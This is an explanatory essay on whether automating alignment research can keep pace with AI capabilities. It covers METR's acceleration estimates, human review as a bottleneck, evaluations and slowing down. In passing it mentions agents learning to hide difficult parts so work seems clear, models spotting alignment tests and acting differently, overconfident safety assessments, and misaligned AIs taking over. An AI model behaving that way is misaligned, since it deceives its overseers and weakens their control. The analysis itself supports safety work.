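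Developers could also train agents for legibility, which means rewarding them for work that people can follow. During training, a person or a weaker AI model might read each paper and answer questions about it, and the agent would get a higher reward if the answers were correct. If the reader only reported whether the paper seemed clear, the agent could learn to leave out the difficult parts. It would be safer to hide mistakes in some papers and test whether the reader finds them. Legibility training could make agents avoid methods that work well but are hard to explain, which would also slow research.

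People would also have less to read if agents compressed a body of research into a few new studies, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. A second agent would then try to predict the original findings from those studies alone.

To see how the scoring might work, suppose 200 papers each answer a yes-or-no question. The second agent predicts 60% of the answers correctly before reading anything and 84% after reading five new studies. One simple score is the share of the missing knowledge that the studies supplied:

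(84 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.6

A high score would show that an agent could reconstruct the research from those five studies, but not that a person could. Developers could check whether people can by giving them a sample of the questions. A more serious weakness is that an average gives every paper equal weight. If one of the 200 papers contains the only sign that a model is dangerous, getting it wrong would lower the score by only 0.0125. Such papers would need more weight, so someone would first have to identify them.

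Writing readable papers also takes time that researchers could spend on new results. In *If math is more than proof*, the maths educator Grant Sanderson (2026) wants new and compelling "motivated explanations" to earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. An alignment team could similarly reward a researcher for explaining an AI agent's discovery.

### What researchers have measured

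Most of the evidence on whether people understand AI-written research is indirect. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study found the agents' papers hard to follow, but there were only two papers. Wen and colleagues measured how complicated the methods were, not whether anyone understood them. The figures on code review show how often people commented on changes, and even a careful comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the whole change. Complaints about the OpenAI papers come from mathematicians who chose to speak up, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

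A direct test could use the two pairs of papers from Kirgis and colleagues' study, since people and agents wrote about the same questions. Researchers new to the subject would read one paper from a pair, then predict how a change to the experiment would affect the results. The test would measure their accuracy and reading time. It would need many more pairs to give a reliable answer. In some pairs, agents would also have to write up the human findings. Otherwise, readers might do badly on an agent's paper only because the research was poor.

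### Relying on what nobody understands

Nguyen makes the main argument against the idea that people must understand research before they act on it. He points out that anyone can use GPS without expertise, and that no single mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. Both examples are fair, but people have good reasons to trust GPS that they might not have for a new AI model. Engineers understand how GPS works, and drivers soon notice its errors because they end up in the wrong place.

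The classification is a less reassuring example, because anyone who used it in the 1990s was relying on a proof with a gap. Mathematicians later filled the gap. If they had failed, the main damage would have been to other papers. A developer that deployed a dangerous model because of a gap in its safety assessment might not have 20 years to fix the gap.

Companies already deploy models that nobody fully understands, as emergent misalignment shows. They rely on tests and on being able to correct mistakes afterwards. Nguyen's argument therefore describes current practice for models that can do only limited harm. The argument gets weaker as models become more capable, because the track record comes only from less capable models and some mistakes might be impossible to undo.

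Sahai considers a similar decision. Suppose an AI system designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant based on principles that no person had conceived of, and robots are ready to build it. People could infer little about its safety from decades of experience with other plants. Sahai would want groups of people to understand why the design works and what justifies confidence in its safety before anyone approves it.

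This doesn't require people to redo the AI's work. Sahai is willing to leave even mathematical guarantees to AI if it can prove them more reliably. But a theorem about the plant holds only within a model of the plant, so people need to understand that model, the experimental evidence for it and where it might be wrong. For an AI system, people would similarly need to know how the evidence supports the safety assessment and which assumptions could undermine it. Assessors would have to notice if ten reassuring papers all depended on one doubtful assumption, but they would not have to read every paper or know why every training method works.

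Sahai takes seriously the position that AI should make the decision too, but objects that enormously important decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. People would at least have to understand the first safety assessment in the bootstrapping plan, because the plan depends on it.

Human approval is not automatically a safeguard either, as Sahai acknowledges. It helps only if the people understand enough to say no. Sahai proposes a reserve of mathematically trained people whom society could call on to study important AI discoveries. For alignment, such people would need to know the field well, and they may not learn it just by reading agents' reports. Gowers recalls trying to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but while trying, he discovered patterns in sequences of numbers, which he understood much better when he met them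 again in his studies. Developers may therefore have to let some people do research that agents could do faster, so that those people can judge the agents' work later.

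## What do these limits mean for plans to automate alignment research?

Automating alignment research would do little for safety if AI development sped up even more. Doubling the pace of alignment research could be plenty if AI development didn't speed up, but far too little if it became four times faster. The limiting stage also determines what a developer should pay for, since extra chips do little for a team that is short of reviewers.

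### What developers say they will do

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety plans in which AI does more of the safety work as it improves. Some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research. At the time of the interview, she said, no company had stated how much of its AI labour it would put into safety during such a period.

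Anthropic ran its weak-to-strong experiment in April 2026 partly to find out how far today's models can speed up alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes improving safeguards gradually, alongside each new model. If research taste proves hard to automate, he would train models on examples of it and have them replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would identify lucky runs but not badly designed experiments.

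Anthropic also has a formal threshold for identifying when AI is speeding up its own development. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version of the company's safety policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, as opposed to growth in computing power, must be a plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company had already met it, based on a METR investigation.

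### A critical period of 6 to 12 months

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They assume that alignment research is limited by how capable AI is. If so, the systems that create the greatest risks will also be by far the best at reducing them, and anything people did earlier will look slow by comparison.

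Cotra holds a milder version of this view. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she describes a "crunch time", which might last about a year by default, after AI has automated most AI research at a leading company but before it becomes uncontrollable. She would use that time to redirect as much AI labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from it, but she doesn't think anyone should wait until then to start.

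Cotra's plan depends on the window lasting at least six months or so, and on people noticing that it has opened. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond. The agents also have to be good at safety research by then, not just at tasks like making the next model learn from fewer examples. Cotra worries that they won't be good enough at subjects such as moral philosophy and policy design. She is less worried about the large part of safety research that resembles ordinary machine-learning research, where her friends already report big speed-ups.

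People also have to be able to use what the agents produce. Cotra, who supports the plan, says that checking everything would slow the work down, while not checking could give misaligned AIs the power to take over. She therefore expects checking to limit the plan until people have good reasons to trust the agents.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses a blunter version of the claim, that most safety research done today is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this may lack ideas, but it grants that their reasoning has some logic. Whether they are right depends on how early and late work combine. Suppose people do 100 units of research before the window opens and agents do 900 units during it. If the two add up, the early work is a tenth of the total. But if people spend that time on ways to tell good results from bad ones, and this raises the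 usable share of the agents' output from a third to two-thirds, their work adds 300 units, three times as much as ordinary research would have.

### Intelligence or institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than AI's intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. For example, a developer might have agents that can do excellent research but no staff to judge the results, no process for acting on them and no computing power set aside for the work.

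Some of the field's history fits this argument. OpenAI's alignment team reportedly never got close to the computing power the company had promised it. When 80,000 Hours asked Cotra why the companies' plan would be most likely to fail, she answered that companies would probably never redirect enough AI labour to safety, rather than that alignment would be too difficult. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety.

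Cotra also expects large organisations to struggle with any sudden change. At Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker she advised at the time, a junior employee's proposal could pass through two to four layers of approval. She did not think that process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour.

These examples show that institutions can limit research, but not that they are the main limit. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents wrote poor papers with more than half of their model budget unspent, and more capable agents might have used the same resources well. They could also take over some institutional work, such as reviewing. The paper's argument is most convincing about timing. A developer can copy an agent quickly, but hiring reviewers or agreeing on rules takes months, which could use up most of a critical period.

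### How fast capabilities are improving

The most detailed outside estimate of the speed of capabilities research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

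The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate later progress, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

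METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of bottlenecks would be very useful for judging which stages limit research, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

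If capabilities are improving twice as fast, researchers' own work must have sped up much more. Cotra estimates how much in three steps:

- Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
- Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. If labour and computing power matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
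- Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. This brings the estimate to about ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

By the same arithmetic, alignment research could speed up more than the search for better algorithms. In Cotra's model, making labour ten times as productive with the same chips makes that search about 3.2 times faster (10^0.5). If labour accounted for 80% of an alignment project and computing power for 20%, the project would go about 6.3 times faster (10^0.8). But labour in this model covers everything researchers do, including checking and understanding results. On well-specified tasks, a score replaces much of that checking. If alignment researchers still have to check and understand results at the old speed, their work will speed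 up much less.

### A race with invented numbers

Suppose researchers working without AI would need 24 months to learn how to align a certain future system, and developers would also need 24 months to build it. Without automation, the alignment work would finish just in time.

Suppose agents make alignment research 2.3 times faster, as in the invented 100-day project, and capabilities research four times faster. The alignment work takes 10.4 months (24/2.3), but the system arrives after six months (24/4). By then, researchers have done 13.8 months of work at the original pace, or 57% of what they need.

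| Scenario | Alignment work finished (months) | System arrives (months) | Alignment work is |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 24 | 24 | Just in time |
| Alignment 2.3 times faster, capabilities 4 times | 10.4 | 6 | 4.4 months late |
| Alignment 3.6 times faster, capabilities 4 times | 6.7 | 6 | 0.7 months late |
| Alignment 2.3 times faster, capabilities 2 times | 10.4 | 12 | 1.6 months early |
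| Both 2.5 times faster | 9.6 | 9.6 | Just in time |

The fourth scenario uses METR's estimate for capabilities, but its result still depends on the invented numbers for alignment. The capabilities speed-up might also not stay constant. Cotra warns that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year.

Months of work are also a crude measure of progress. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* notes that there is no objective way to compare the speed of alignment and capabilities research. The important question is whether researchers have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time a system reaches it. The post argues that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some alignment tasks are unsafe to verify.

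Capabilities research could also slow down for the same reasons as alignment research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that companies can't use unsafe systems effectively to automate research, so unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities. Carlsmith points out that trouble evaluating research can also slow the automation of capabilities work. But this slowdown helps only with problems that developers notice. They will soon fix an agent whose code keeps crashing, but an agent that writes overconfident safety assessments may seem perfectly useful to them.

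### Matching the remedy to the limit

A developer could look for signs of which stage is holding its alignment research back:

| Limit | Likely sign | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Approved experiments wait for chips | Reserve computing power |
| Verification | Methods with high scores fail on new tests | Build evaluations early |
| Review | Results wait for a reader, or people approve them without comment | Train and pay reviewers |
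| Comprehension | Assessors can't explain which assumptions their conclusion depends on | Demand readable work |

If none of these remedies works in time, the developer can still slow down.

**Reserving computing power.** Cotra recommends that companies steadily raise the share of AI labour and computing power that goes to safety, so that they don't have to shift abruptly at the critical moment. A company that already devotes 20% to safety will find it easier to reach 50% than one that devotes 1%.

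Reserving chips would be expensive, and a company that did so could fall behind competitors that didn't. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that companies could agree to spend half of their computing power on safety so that none would fall behind. Cotra thought such a contract would probably conflict with antitrust law. A government could impose the rule instead, but Cotra doubts that regulators currently have enough technical expertise to enforce it.

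In a critical period, the leading company might keep its best models to itself or charge outside funders far more for them. Cotra suggests that funders could invest in chip companies, so that their funds would grow as computing power became more expensive. They could also buy chips and rent them out until they were needed for safety research, but they would still need a deal with a developer to run the latest models on those chips.

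Building evaluations early would give agents more time to use them. People may need months to find a score worth improving, even if agents can then improve it within days. Suppose a developer has a six-month window and needs ten evaluations. If each takes one team two months to build, five teams would spend four of the six months building them. If the evaluations are ready beforehand, agents can use the whole window.

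However, evaluations go out of date. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* published an analysis of 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This makes good results on alignment tests less reassuring. Chen and colleagues also note that benchmarks need adjusting as more capable models find the tasks too easy. It may therefore be better to invest in people and tools that can produce new evaluations quickly than to stockpile finished ones. A developer could also keep some evaluations secret from the agents until the end.

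**Training and paying reviewers.** Automatic scores don't remove the need for reviewers, even in programming. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would reject about half of the code that recent agents wrote for one benchmark, even though it passed the automatic tests.

Reviewers would cost a large company relatively little. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results a week, and each takes a reviewer four hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, reviewing would cost $600,000 a week, or about $31 million a year. Finding 100 qualified people to do it full-time would be harder. Many of them would be alignment researchers who would have to give up their own work, and companies could also offer them jobs in capabilities research. New reviewers take years to train, so a developer would probably need to start training them before a backlog appears.

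Human review also limits speed. Cotra expects AI research to become extremely fast only if AIs also do most of the management, approval and review. She wants companies to publish the share of code changes that are both written and reviewed mostly by AI, because it would show how much they already rely on AI's judgement. A company that requires human review would be slower than one that doesn't, so it would face pressure to relax the rule. It could do so by requiring human review only for the results that matter most to a safety assessment.

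**Demanding readable work.** If people are slow to understand results, agents could spend more effort on explaining them. In the faster, 28-day version of the invented project, agents spend three days on their stages, and people spend eight on understanding and deciding. If clearer writing made the agents' stages take 20% longer but halved the time people needed, it would add 0.6 days and save four.

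The disadvantage would be greater if agents had to give up good methods that are hard to explain, because a competitor without such a rule could use them. Readable work can also mislead people. Cotra notes that people can easily train an AI to write plans that sound good by approving the ones they like. Training it to carry out a plan that takes a year is much harder, because nobody knows for a long time whether the plan has worked.

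### Slowing down

Slowing capabilities gives every other remedy more time. In the first automated scenario above, a delay of 4.4 months would be enough.

Delaying a model's public release may not achieve this, because the company can still use the model in its own research. Cotra therefore considers how AI labour is divided. By default, almost all of it might go into building better AI, and a complete pause would cut that share to zero. A company or government could choose any share in between and put the rest into safety. If there were a clear warning that a one-year transition to vastly superhuman AI was about to begin, Cotra would try to stretch the transition to ten years or more. She would prefer gradual progress to a long pause followed by a sudden jump.

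The main objection to waiting is competition. Cotra expects the leading companies to be about a month apart when the critical period begins. If one of them waited 4.4 months on its own, the delay would mostly change which company got there first. *From AGI to ASI* lists how to design a deliberate slowdown in practice, such as whether to tax or prohibit AI development, as an open research question.

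An agreement would also need a trigger that people trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 based on one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but concluded that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a decision depends on whether a number is slightly above or below two, the company that would have to slow down should not be the only one calculating it.

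Some of the people who would have to agree are at least open to the idea. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. Cotra also proposes that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, instead of only when they release a product. Outsiders could then notice an acceleration entirely inside a company. Companies may resist publishing more revealing figures, such as how quickly they make new discoveries, because these could help competitors or worry investors.

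### Why automate if the gains are limited?

Even modest automation is valuable if capabilities research is going to speed up anyway. In the hypothetical race, people working without agents would do only six months of alignment work before the system arrived and would finish 18 months late. With agents, they would finish 4.4 months late. A delay of a few months may be much easier to negotiate than one of a year and a half.

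Agents could also help with other defences while alignment research waits for reviewers or chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggests having them find and repair software flaws in power grids and weapons systems, or work on detecting new pathogens. She points out that people have often used a technology to deal with the problems it created, as police use cars to deal with criminals who drive, though she accepts that society had much longer to adapt to cars. For things that take a long time to make, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, she would start now rather than wait for better AI.

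The case for automation is weaker if automating alignment research itself speeds up capabilities research, a risk Leike raised when he first proposed the idea. Suppose tools built for alignment research make capabilities research go four times as fast as before, when it would otherwise have gone twice as fast. People then have six months before the system arrives instead of 12, and do 13.8 months' worth of alignment work instead of 12. They gain 1.8 months' worth of research but lose six months in which they could have trained reviewers, built evaluations or negotiated a slowdown.
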